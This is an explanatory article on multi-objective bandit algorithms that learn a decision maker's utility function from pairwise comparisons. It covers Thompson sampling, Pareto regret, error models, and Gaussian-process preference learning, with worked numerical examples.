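# Learning a decision maker's utility function from pairwise comparisons in multi-objective bandits

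## Choosing among options when the decision maker's priorities are unknown

In a multi-objective bandit, a learner chooses repeatedly among options, and each choice produces results on several scales. For example, an ambulance service testing plans for where to station its vehicles wants to respond quickly, save fuel and reduce the strain on its drivers, and no plan is likely to be best for all three. The right choice depends on how much response time the service's director would give up for a given saving in fuel. She probably cannot state that trade-off as a number, but she can say which of two sets of results she prefers. One family of learning algorithms infers the trade-off from her comparisons while still learning what results each plan produces.

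Researchers call the director the decision maker or user, each plan an arm, and each scale an objective. They define the objectives so that higher values are always better, so fuel consumption gets a minus sign. Pulling an arm means trying a plan once and seeing one noisy result.

### One objective: regret and Thompson sampling

The vocabulary of bandit problems comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The single-objective problem is much older than the multi-objective one. Researchers have worked on the single-objective problem since the Second World War, according to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017). The tutorial's standard example is the Bernoulli bandit, in which every pull ends in success or failure and each arm has a fixed success rate. The learner, the algorithm choosing the arms, does not know these rates.

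Suppose the ambulance service cares only about whether a vehicle arrives within the target time, and has two plans. Plan A succeeds on 70% of calls and plan B on 50%, though nobody knows these figures yet. Every call under plan B then costs 0.2 of a success on average. Regret is the sum of such losses over T rounds:

R(T) = Σₜ [µ(b) − µ(aₜ)]

Here µ(a) is the mean reward of arm a, b is the best arm, and aₜ is the arm that the learner pulls in round t. The learner faces a dilemma between exploration and exploitation. It cannot keep regret at zero, because it has to try B to discover that B is worse, but if it stops choosing A after a few unlucky calls, it loses 0.2 on every later call.

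Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson published in 1933, resolves the dilemma by randomizing the choice of arm. *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Yahyaa and Manderick, 2015) describes the version for outcomes that are either successes or failures. The learner counts each arm's successes and failures, starting both counts at one. The two counts determine a Beta distribution, which is the posterior over that arm's success rate. The posterior gives the probabilities the learner assigns to the possible rates after seeing the data. In each round, the learner draws one rate at random from each arm's posterior, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and adds the outcome to that arm's counts.

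Suppose plan A has had seven successes and three failures, and plan B one of each. The posteriors are Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67, and Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5. B's posterior is wide because it is based on only two calls, so a draw from it beats a draw from A's about 27% of the time, and this is the chance that the learner tries B next. If B fails on that call, the chance drops to 14%, and if it succeeds, the chance rises to 41%. Nobody has to set a schedule for exploration, since the learner tries B less often as evidence against it accumulates.

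Lai and Robbins established a lower bound on regret in 1985. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) restates their result, any consistent rule that attains the lower bound must, in the long run, pull each inferior arm at least log T / KL times, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how easily data distinguish that arm's rewards from the best arm's. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives about 79 pulls of the worse plan in a thousand rounds and about 158 in a million. These figures are asymptotic and only a rough guide at a thousand rounds, but they show how slowly regret grows, since a thousand times as many rounds only doubles it. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) proved that the regret of Thompson sampling with two arms also grows logarithmically, and their follow-up, *Further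 Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), showed that it attains the Lai–Robbins bound asymptotically. With one objective, then, a simple rule is close to the best possible, which makes it the natural benchmark for the harder problem.

### Several objectives

In the multi-objective version of the problem, each pull returns a vector r with one number per objective. The mean of these vectors for arm a is its value vector µ(a). Drugan and Nowe (2013) set out this version in *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms*, along with the difficulty that "best arm" no longer has an obvious meaning, since one arm can respond faster than another but use more fuel.

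A utility function u restores the meaning. It maps a value vector to one number that expresses how much the decision maker likes it, and her best arm b is the one with the highest u(µ(b)). The loss that matters to her is the user regret:

Σₜ [u(µ(b)) − u(µ(aₜ))]

*Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition. The learner does not know u, so it has to learn about both the arms' rewards and the decision maker's preferences. If it knew u, it could rank the arms by a single number, and the problem would differ little from a single-objective bandit.

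The one assumption researchers nearly always make about u is monotonicity, which means that raising one objective without lowering another never makes the decision maker worse off. This follows from an objective being something the decision maker wants more of. A value vector µ Pareto-dominates µ′ when µᵢ ≥ µ′ᵢ on every objective i and µⱼ > µ′ⱼ on at least one objective j. Under a monotone utility, a Pareto-dominated arm can at best tie with the arm that dominates it, so the learner may drop it without asking the decision maker. The arms that no other arm dominates form the Pareto front.

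A much stronger assumption is that utility is linear, a weighted sum u(µ) = w₁µ₁ + … + w_dµ_d over the d objectives, with non-negative weights that add up to one. It is popular because it reduces learning a utility function to learning d weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where the assumption is correct, that of goods traded on an open market, where the weights are the prices. But a person who wants a balance between objectives, or who stops caring about fuel once the saving is large enough, does not have a linear utility.

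### Five arms that no set of weights can rank correctly

A small test problem from Roijers and colleagues, with five arms and two objectives, shows what goes wrong. The decision maker's utility is u(µ) = 6.25·µ₁·µ₂, where µ₁ and µ₂ are the values on the two objectives and negative values count as zero. She likes balance, and a zero on either objective makes the result worthless to her. In the last column, w is the weight that a linear utility puts on the first objective, with 1 − w on the second.

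| Value vector | Pareto-dominated? | Product utility | User regret per pull | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | yes, by (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.8w |
| (0.1, 0.9) | no | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.9 − 0.8w |
| (0.4, 0.4) | no | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0) | yes, by (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8w |
| (0.9, 0.1) | no | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.1 + 0.8w |

The middle arm, (0.4, 0.4), is her best, but no linear utility selects it. Let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second. The middle arm has the same value on both objectives, so it scores 0.4 for every w. The scores of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) add up to (0.9 − 0.8w) + (0.1 + 0.8w) = 1, so the better of the two always scores at least 0.5. A learner restricted to linear utilities will therefore never settle on the arm she wants, however many questions it asks her.

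Engineers commonly set the weights by hand, watch the resulting behaviour and adjust. Hayes and colleagues object that this process is half-blind and leaves the engineer guessing at a trade-off that is somebody else's to make. It would work even less well here because, by the same arithmetic, the arm (0.1, 0.9) comes out on top for every w below 0.5 and the arm (0.9, 0.1) for every w above 0.5. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.49 changes nothing, while raising it slightly further, past 0.5, switches the choice from one extreme arm to the other. The balanced option is never chosen.

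An earlier example by Drugan and Nowe suggests that weights can miss compromise arms even when the outer arms are not extreme. Four of their arms lie close together on the Pareto front, at (0.55, 0.5), (0.53, 0.51), (0.52, 0.54) and (0.5, 0.57), and no weights select either of the middle two. The arm at (0.52, 0.54) is only 0.002 below the straight line that joins the outer two. Whether weights can select an arm depends on whether it lies below such a line, and nothing guarantees that the interesting compromises in a real decision problem lie above it.

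### Why Pareto optimality is not enough

If weights can mislead, a learner might ignore the decision maker's preferences and accept any arm on the Pareto front. Much of the literature on multi-objective bandits takes this approach, and its usual measure is Pareto regret. For each pull, this is the smallest amount that must be added to all of the arm's objectives so that no other arm dominates it. The amount is 0.1 for (0, 0.8) in the table and zero for each of the three arms on the front.

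Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, prove that Pareto regret need be no larger, up to constant factors, than regret with a single objective. Their algorithm looks for an objective on which one arm is clearly ahead of the rest, and once the data confirm the lead, it pulls that arm for all remaining rounds. With K arms and a largest lead of g on any objective, Pareto regret over T rounds is of the order K log T / g, and the number of objectives does not multiply it.

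The result is sound, and it also shows that low Pareto regret is a weak requirement. In the five-arm problem, the algorithm would end up on (0.1, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.1), each the best arm on one objective. It would then have no Pareto regret, while the decision maker lost 0.4375 on every pull, or about 437 over a thousand pulls. Guan and Xu point out that even a dominated arm can have zero Pareto regret, as an arm at (1, 0) does when there is another at (1, 1).

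Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025) prove in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* that whenever the Pareto front has at least two arms, any algorithm that ignores preferences has regret that grows in proportion to T for some decision makers. They give the example of a system that recommends restaurants. An expensive restaurant with excellent food and a cheap one with plain food can both be Pareto-optimal, and a recommender that treats all customers alike will sooner or later send a person on a budget to the expensive one.

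Suppose one person cares only about the first objective and another cares only about the second. Among the five arms, each person's best arm is worth 0.9 to them, so pulling an arm with value vector (µ₁, µ₂) gives the two people a combined loss of 1.8 − (µ₁ + µ₂). No arm has values that add up to more than 1, so the combined loss is at least 0.8 per pull. An algorithm that ignores preferences treats both people the same way, so at least one of them must lose at least 0.4 per pull on average, however long it runs. More data about the arms cannot lower this bound, because the missing information is about the person's priorities.

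Knowing which objective the decision maker ranks first is also not enough. Cao, Shi and Shroff give the example of a diner who puts price first but would still rather pay $10 for a good meal than $9.50 for a poor one. A strict priority order would choose the poor meal because it ignores how much more she is willing to pay for better quality.

### The utility of the average and the average of the utilities

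User regret applies u to an arm's mean result, a modelling choice that matters when u is not linear. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria: "scalarised expected returns" is the utility of the average result, u(E[r]), and "expected scalarised returns" is the average utility of the individual results, E[u(r)]. In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for a late arrival with an early one, so the first criterion fits. If her employer fines her for each late arrival, every journey counts separately and the second fits. The second also fits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

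The two criteria always agree for a linear utility but can disagree completely for the product utility. For example, a treatment scored on effectiveness and freedom from side effects might give (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, so that it either works with the worst possible side effects or does nothing and causes no harm. Its mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the utility at the mean is 6.25 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.5625, higher than for any of the five arms, yet every outcome has zero utility. The gap comes from the correlation between the objectives. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so the mean product here is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Roijers and colleagues gave their five arms uncorrelated noise with a small variance (0.005 on each objective), so the two criteria agree almost exactly for the middle arm.

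If the learner alternates between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the average result over the whole run is (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle arm on both objectives. User regret still adds 0.4375 for every one of these pulls, because it uses the utility of each pulled arm's own mean rather than the utility of the average over the run. The middle arm is therefore the right choice for a user who cares about the typical result of each pull, but the wrong one for a user who cares only about the overall result. Roijers and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the first kind of user is a limitation of their regret measure.

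It also affects the questions. When a query shows the decision maker two value vectors, she compares averages. She would truthfully say she prefers (0.5, 0.5), the average for the all-or-nothing treatment, to (0.4, 0.4), but her answer would be a poor guide to which treatment she should take.

### Learning first and asking afterwards, or asking along the way

The older way to deal with an unknown u is to find a coverage set, a set of arms (or, in sequential problems, of policies, meaning complete rules for acting) that contains a best one for every utility function considered possible. The less one assumes about u, the larger this set has to be. In the five-arm problem, it needs all three arms on the Pareto front if u may be any monotone function, but only the two outer arms if u must be linear. Hayes and colleagues point out that if the decision maker accepts random mixtures of policies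 and judges them by their average, mixing policies from the smaller, linear set is enough to build a best policy for every monotone utility. The alternating learner above is an example. They also note that patients would probably object to having their medicine picked at random.

When the decision maker's priorities are unknown, an algorithm can first learn the set of Pareto-optimal arms and then let the decision maker choose from it. For example, *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (2025) aims to identify all Pareto-optimal arms as fast as possible, subject to a constraint on correctness, without counting the rewards along the way. This approach can suit problems such as the water reservoir described by Hayes and colleagues, where farmers want water stored for the summer and residents on the shore want protection from floods. Nobody can state all these parties'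 preferences in advance, but a council can choose from a set of worked-out plans. The set also stays useful when preferences change, for instance after an election.

Mapping the Pareto front first takes many measurements, though, because the front is often very large and the learner has to measure carefully even arms that the decision maker would immediately reject. In the five-arm problem, the learner has to establish that (0.1, 0.9) dominates (0, 0.8), a difference of 0.1 on each objective, even though someone who wants balance has no use for either arm. The assumption that rewards during learning are unimportant also fails whenever the learner is trying arms in real use. As Roijers and colleagues note, the ambulances may well be on the road while the service is still comparing plans.

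Alternatively, the learner can occasionally query the decision maker during learning, usually by asking which of two value vectors she prefers, since people answer such comparisons more consistently than they give scores. It uses the answers to concentrate its pulls on arms she might want, with the aim of keeping user regret low from the start. These algorithms, most of them based on Thompson sampling, maintain one posterior over the arms and another over the utility function. They need a person who is available during learning, and their early questions rest on rough estimates of the arms. They are also less general, because they find one arm for one person. If she changes her mind, or a successor with other priorities takes over, the learner may know very little about the arms it neglected. This approach was still the less common one in 2026; Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient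 Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, describe most multi-objective bandit methods as aimed at finding Pareto-optimal arms, without regard to a particular user's trade-offs.

### How the problem differs from dueling bandits

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys dueling bandits, a separate problem that also involves learning from comparisons. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms in every round and sees only which one wins. Arm i beats arm j with a fixed probability qᵢⱼ, which the learner estimates from repeated duels. It never sees a reward or a vector of rewards. The regret of a duel is the average of the probabilities that the best arm would beat each of the two chosen arms, minus one half. If the best arm would beat one of them 80% of the time and the other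 60%, the regret is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 − 0.5 = 0.2. Total regret stops growing only once the learner pits the best arm against itself.

In the multi-objective problem, pulls and questions are separate. Each pull reveals a full reward vector without requiring the decision maker to answer anything. A question concerns value vectors estimated from all the pulls so far, whereas a duel, as Roijers and colleagues point out, concerns single pulls. Comparing vectors lets the learner generalize from an answer. If the decision maker prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), she reveals something about the shape of u, and hence about every arm with similar values, including arms that no question has mentioned. In a dueling bandit without further structure, a duel between two arms provides evidence only about that pair, and with twenty arms there are 190 pairs.

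This efficiency depends on the assumption that a utility function exists. Preferences in a dueling bandit may form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and it is then unclear what the best arm is. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat such cycles as a problem that each method has to handle or rule out by assumption. A utility function assigns every value vector a number, so the preferences it represents cannot form a cycle. If a decision maker's answers do, a multi-objective learner has to attribute the cycle to errors in her answers, even if she meant every one.

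## Turning answers into a belief about the utility function

To allow for errors in the decision maker's answers, the learner needs a model of how they arise. The usual model supposes that she has a true utility for every value vector but no exact access to it. When a query shows her v and v′, she forms two slightly wrong impressions, u(v) + ε and u(v′) + ε′, and names the vector with the higher one. The model gives the probability of each answer under any candidate utility function, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

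P(u | answers) ∝ P(u) · P(answers | u)

The prior P(u) is how plausible each utility function is before the first question. The left-hand side is the posterior, which Thompson sampling draws its guesses from.

### How often people name the wrong vector

If ε and ε′ are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2·σ. The chance that she names v is then

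P(v ≻ v′) = Φ([u(v) − u(v′)] / (√2·σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the probit model, which Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, made part of a method that later work on multi-objective bandits adopted. The logistic or Bradley–Terry model uses a different curve of much the same shape, with a scale s in place of σ:

P(v ≻ v′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(v) − u(v′)] / s))

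Under both models, she is equally likely to choose either of two vectors with equal utility, and her errors become rarer as the gap widens. In the five-arm problem, (0.4, 0.4) has utility 1 and (0.1, 0.9) has 0.5625. She chooses the better one 85% of the time under both the probit model with σ = 0.3 and the logistic model with s = 0.25. The models differ more over large gaps. For a gap of 1.5, the error rate is about one in 5,000 answers under the probit model and one in 400 under the logistic model, so a single error over such a gap, perhaps from a misread screen, distorts a probit posterior more. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, considered the two models similar enough to run experiments with normal errors only.

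A cruder model gives the decision maker a fixed error rate η, regardless of the difference in utility between the two options. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) sets η to 0.05. Wang and colleagues object that people err mostly when two options are close, whereas this fixed rate implies that she picks the better of two almost identical vectors 95% of the time. The objection matters most late in learning, when the remaining arms are often close in utility and the learner most needs an accurate estimate of how reliable each answer is.

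*Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth, 2016) lets people who would rather not choose answer "equal". Its model gives this answer a probability of 100% when the two utilities are identical, 32% when they differ by one standard deviation of a tolerance that the method estimates, and 5% when they differ by two.

All these models multiply the probabilities of separate answers, which treats the errors as independent. If the decision maker has misunderstood what one of the scales measures, she will make the same mistake every time, and further questions will make the learner more certain of the wrong utility function.

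### What comparisons cannot reveal

The formulas use only the difference u(v) − u(v′). Adding 10 to every utility changes no answer, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. They cannot determine the unit either, because doubling both u and σ leaves every probability unchanged. Once the learner fixes σ, the frequency of the decision maker's errors measures the gap between two vectors in multiples of her noise.

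If the decision maker never errs, her answers reveal only how she ranks the possible results. Someone with utility 6.25·µ₁·µ₂ and someone whose utility is the square of that would answer every question the same way. The ranking is enough to choose an arm by its mean result. It is not enough to choose an arm by the average utility of its single results, because that average depends on the gaps between utilities, which squaring changes.

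### Linear utility: logistic regression on differences

With a linear utility, the gap between two vectors is w·v − w·v′, which equals w·d for the difference vector d = v − v′. The logistic model becomes

P(v ≻ v′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d))

This is ordinary logistic regression with d as the input. It has no intercept, because the order in which she sees the two vectors should not change which one she prefers. The scale s is now part of w, so the weights no longer have to add up to one. Weights of (2, 3) and (20, 30) express the same trade-off, but the second pair implies that she makes far fewer errors. Dividing the weights by their sum recovers the trade-off.

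The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. It works badly when there are few answers. Suppose her only answer is that she prefers (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). Then d = (−0.8, 0.8), and her answer has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8(w₂ − w₁))). This keeps rising towards one as w₂ grows, so no finite weights are best. A program that searches for the best weights will keep increasing w₂, making the first objective negligible by comparison.

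The decision maker's answer showed only that w₂ is larger than w₁, so the true weights might be 0.45 and 0.55. Putting all the weight on the second objective can also be a permanent mistake, because it leaves no doubt about which arm she likes best, and a learner that queries her only when there is doubt will never query her again.

A second answer can balance the weights without solving the problem. If she also prefers (0.6, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.7), then weights of 5 and 6 are consistent with both answers and give each a probability of 69%. Weights of 50 and 60 make both answers almost certain, so maximum likelihood now keeps increasing both weights together. The trade-off looks sensible, but the fitted model implies that she never errs.

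Bayesian logistic regression adds a prior on w. As the weights become more extreme, the prior penalizes them more and more heavily, while the gain in fit levels off. With a normal prior in which each weight has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the most probable weights after the first answer alone are about 4.26 and 5.74, or 43% and 57% of the total, where maximum likelihood gave 0% and 100%. The posterior still leaves roughly a one in five chance that the decision maker cares more about the first objective, so the learner has reason to keep asking.

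A normal prior allows negative weights, which contradict monotonicity, so either its mean must be well above zero or the learner must discard negative draws. The size of the mean also encodes an assumption about how reliable the decision maker is. Because a normal prior multiplied by a logistic curve is not normal, the learner has to approximate the posterior.

### Linear utility: a list of candidates

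Reymond and colleagues replace the formula and its approximation with a list of candidate weight vectors, called particles, each with a probability. All candidates start equally probable. After every answer, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by 1 − η if the candidate is consistent with the answer and by η otherwise, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To draw from the posterior, it picks a candidate at random according to these probabilities.

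This example uses ten candidates for the first weight w, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The second weight is 1 − w, and the error rate is 0.05. She gives the same two answers as before.

Her first answer is that she prefers (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). A candidate gives these scores of 0.9 − 0.8w and 0.1 + 0.8w, so it matches her answer if w is below 0.5. Five candidates match, and the probability of each rises from 10% to 19%, while that of each of the other five falls to 1%.

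Next she prefers (0.6, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.7). The scores are 0.5 + 0.1w and 0.7 − 0.5w, so a candidate is consistent with this answer if w is above one third. Only 0.35 and 0.45 are consistent with both answers. Each of them has a factor of 0.95 · 0.95 = 0.9025, and each of the other eight has a factor of 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0475. The ten factors add up to 2.185, so 0.35 and 0.45 each have a probability of 41.3%, or about 83% together.

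The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the logistic model and s = 0.1.

| Candidate w | After the first answer | After both, fixed error rate | After both, logistic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.15 | 19% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.35 | 19% | 41.3% | 23.4% |
| 0.45 | 19% | 41.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.55 | 1% | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| 0.65 | 1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
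| 0.75 | 1% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 1% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 2.2% | under 0.1% |

With logistic errors, the same two candidates hold only 46% of the probability. A person with w = 0.25 would find the second pair almost equally good (the scores are 0.525 and 0.575), so choosing the lower-scoring one is only weak evidence against that candidate. A person with w = 0.95 would have had to overlook a gap of 0.72 in the first pair, which nearly rules out that candidate. The fixed error rate treats both disagreements alike. After two questions, the learner's confidence therefore depends a good deal on the error model as well as the person's answers.

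A nonzero error rate also lets the method handle contradictory answers. Suppose the learner repeats the first question and the decision maker now gives the opposite answer. Every candidate agrees with one of these answers and disagrees with the other, so the two cancel and only the answer to the second question still affects the belief. With an error rate of zero, the contradiction would have eliminated all ten candidates.

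In their experiments with two objectives, Reymond and colleagues spread 100 particles evenly over the possible weights. This method is simple, works with a prior of any shape and can represent a belief with several peaks, but the number of particles needed to cover the weights grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### Curved utilities from a known family

A candidate can be any list of parameters that defines a utility function, not just a set of weights, so a learner given the right family of functions is not limited to linear utility. Dewancker and colleagues propose a family that gives each objective its own rising curve between 0 and 1 and multiplies the curves together. Each curve is the distribution function of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters. When every parameter is one, the curves are straight lines and the utility is the product µ₁·µ₂, which ranks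 the five arms as the decision maker does. Every utility function in the family is monotone.

They fit the parameters by maximizing the probability of the answers. They tested the model on simulated users with known utility functions, asking ten questions per objective. They then compared how the true and learned utility functions ranked 10,000 random vectors, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

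With questions chosen at random, the correlation was 0.88 for the linear utility f₁ + 2f₂, which corresponds to ordering about 94% of pairs correctly. That is respectable for a function outside the family, since a product is zero whenever one factor is zero and a sum is not. The correlation was lower for users with hard limits. It was 0.65 for a user who wanted a low f₁ provided that f₂ exceeded 0.6. For two users with limits among three objectives, it was between 0.21 and 0.33, depending on how the method chose its questions. Ties may explain part of that drop, because most random vectors break the limits and such a user considers them all equally bad.

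Results like these depend on how closely the user's utility function resembles the assumed family, which nobody knows in advance. Wang and colleagues consider this resemblance too strong an assumption for real applications.

### Utilities of unknown shape: Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The learner therefore never has to represent a whole utility function. To compare five arms, it needs only a joint normal distribution over their five utilities, which it specifies before the first answer and then updates.

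Roijers and colleagues set the prior mean m(v) to 0 for every vector v, which is a common choice. Since the zero point of utility is arbitrary, this just means that all vectors have the same expected utility before the decision maker compares any.

Next comes the kernel, which determines how strongly the utilities of two vectors depend on each other. The squared exponential kernel is

k(v, v′) = exp(−‖v − v′‖² / (2φ))

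where ‖v − v′‖ is the distance between the vectors. The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that φ controls. It encodes the assumption that utility is smooth, so that a small change in results never causes a jump in how much she likes them. Since k(v, v) = 1, every utility has a prior variance of one, which also settles the unit. With φ = 0.25, the correlation is 0.96 between (0.1, 0.9) and its close neighbour (0, 0.8), 0.51 between (0.4, 0.4) and either of the outer arms on the front, and 0.08 between those two outer arms.

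Under the probit model, the likelihood of M answers given a vector f of utilities is the product over m of Φ([f(vₘ) − f(v′ₘ)] / (√2·σ)), where vₘ is the winner and v′ₘ the loser of the mth comparison.

Multiplying a normal prior by these terms does not give a normal posterior. An answer removes most of the probability from functions that rank the pair the other way and leaves the rest nearly untouched, so the result is lopsided, and with many answers no simple formula gives its mean or spread. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. To find the peak, they minimize

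S(f) = −Σₘ ln Φ([f(vₘ) − f(v′ₘ)] / (√2·σ)) + ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f

where Σ is the matrix of kernel values between all the compared vectors. The first term penalizes utilities that make her answers improbable, and the second penalizes utilities that are improbable under the prior. They prove that S is convex, so a standard routine such as Newton's method cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term at the peak, the approximate posterior has covariance (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹. The kernel then carries the result over to vectors that no question has mentioned.

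Most of the computing time goes to a calculation that grows with n³, where n is the number of distinct vectors in the questions, not the number of answers. This keeps the calculation small if she compares the same twenty vectors repeatedly. In a bandit, however, the estimates she sees change as the pulls accumulate, so every question can add two new vectors. Chu and Ghahramani also set φ and σ from the data, by choosing the values that make her answers, taken together, most probable.

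A single answer shows what the method infers. Suppose she prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9), with φ = 0.25 and σ = 0.3.

| Value vector | Correlation with the winner | Correlation with the loser | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.51 | +0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.51 | 1 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.96 | −0.22 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.08 | +0.22 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.53 | 0.07 | +0.23 |

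Each estimate is proportional to the vector's correlation with the winner minus its correlation with the loser. The answer therefore lowers the estimate for (0, 0.8), which lies next to the loser, and raises the estimates for the two arms on the far side. These estimates are weak, since every utility has a prior standard deviation of 1. Still, one answer about two arms has changed the estimates for all five, which illustrates why the method needs few questions.

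The example also shows the approximation's error. For a single answer, the exact posterior is easy to calculate, and it gives an 87% chance that (0.4, 0.4) has the higher utility of the pair. The Laplace approximation gives 80%, because it is centred on the posterior's peak, which is not at the mean when the distribution is lopsided. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared Laplace's method and expectation propagation, another approximation, against long simulations and found expectation propagation more accurate. Their problem was classification, but predicting which of two vectors she will choose has nearly the same mathematical form, so the finding probably applies here too.

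Chu and Ghahramani's model is nevertheless still in use. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses it for the utility function. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) builds on it to create a broader framework that also covers people who cannot tell similar options apart, and provides a software library.

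Roijers and colleagues tested how well a bandit learner using such a model tolerates errors in the user's answers. Their simulated users had two objectives and randomly generated polynomial utilities that ranged from about 1 for the worst of twenty arms to about 5 for the best. Regret was similar with noise of 0.1 and 0.5. With noise of 1.0, it rose suddenly in many runs after a series of wrong answers led the learner to a worse arm, though at least one of those runs later recovered. If these noise figures are standard deviations, a user choosing between two arms whose utilities differ by 0.5 picks the worse one about 36% of the time at noise of 1.0, 24% at 0.5 and almost never at 0.1. The method's performance at noise of 0.5 is encouraging, but the simulated users' errors were independent, as the model assumes.

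### Three ways to use monotonicity

In the last two rows of the table, the estimate for (0.8, 0) is higher than the one for (0.9, 0.1), although (0.9, 0.1) is better on both objectives. This error arises because the kernel depends only on distance, and (0.8, 0) is slightly nearer the winner and slightly further from the loser. Roijers and colleagues note that a Gaussian process cannot strictly enforce monotonicity, and that none of the approximate remedies they knew of worked directly with the probit likelihood. Researchers have therefore used monotonicity outside the model instead of building it in.

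One way is to change the prior mean from zero to a linear function that weights all objectives equally, as Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) do in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. Better results then start out with higher utility. The final estimate can still be nonlinear, because the kernel lets the function bend to fit the answers.

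With a prior mean of (µ₁ + µ₂)/2, the same single answer gives estimated utilities of 0.75 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.66 for (0.8, 0), which is the right order. But her actual favourite, (0.4, 0.4), gets 0.69. The linear mean has pushed the extreme arm (0.9, 0.1) above it, and that arm stays ahead until enough answers outweigh the prior.

Zintgraf and colleagues also add virtual comparisons, which the learner answers itself. The ideal point combines the best value found on each objective, and the nadir point combines the worst. For the five arms these are (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 0). She will prefer (0.4, 0.4) to the nadir point and the ideal point to (0.4, 0.4), so the learner records both answers without asking her. It does the same for every vector that it shows her. Unlike the linear mean, these comparisons cannot be wrong, but they are weaker because they fix only the two ends of the utility function,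 which can still dip in between.

The third way leaves the model unchanged and removes dominated arms from the choice. Roijers and colleagues do this in every round. The learner draws a plausible value vector for each arm, discards the arms that another arm dominates in that draw, and only then applies the Gaussian process to the rest. In the example, this eliminates (0.8, 0) before its inflated estimate can affect the choice.

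But removing arms uses only part of what monotonicity implies. If she prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9), she must also prefer (0.5, 0.45) to (0.05, 0.85), because (0.5, 0.45) is better in both objectives than the vector she chose and (0.05, 0.85) is worse in both than the one she rejected. Neither (0.5, 0.45) nor (0.05, 0.85) dominates the other, so both survive the pruning. The Gaussian process can still predict this preference because these vectors are close to the ones she compared, but not with certainty.

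### The test of the linear mean and the virtual comparisons

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the first two devices on simulated users with five objectives, with 100 runs per setting. A user's utility was a weighted sum of five randomly generated rising curves, one per objective. Some curves were cubic polynomials and others climbed in steps. The noise was low, with σ = 0.01 on utilities between 0 and 1. The researchers recorded the utility the method had reached after each question and averaged the results over several types of question.

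Adding monotonicity information improved performance, at least at first, compared with using a zero mean and no virtual comparisons. The linear mean gave a large advantage in the first few questions because it directed the search towards promising vectors, but keeping it throughout eventually reduced performance below that of the zero mean. Virtual comparisons had no such drawback. The best combination was a linear mean for the first five questions, then a zero mean, with virtual comparisons throughout.

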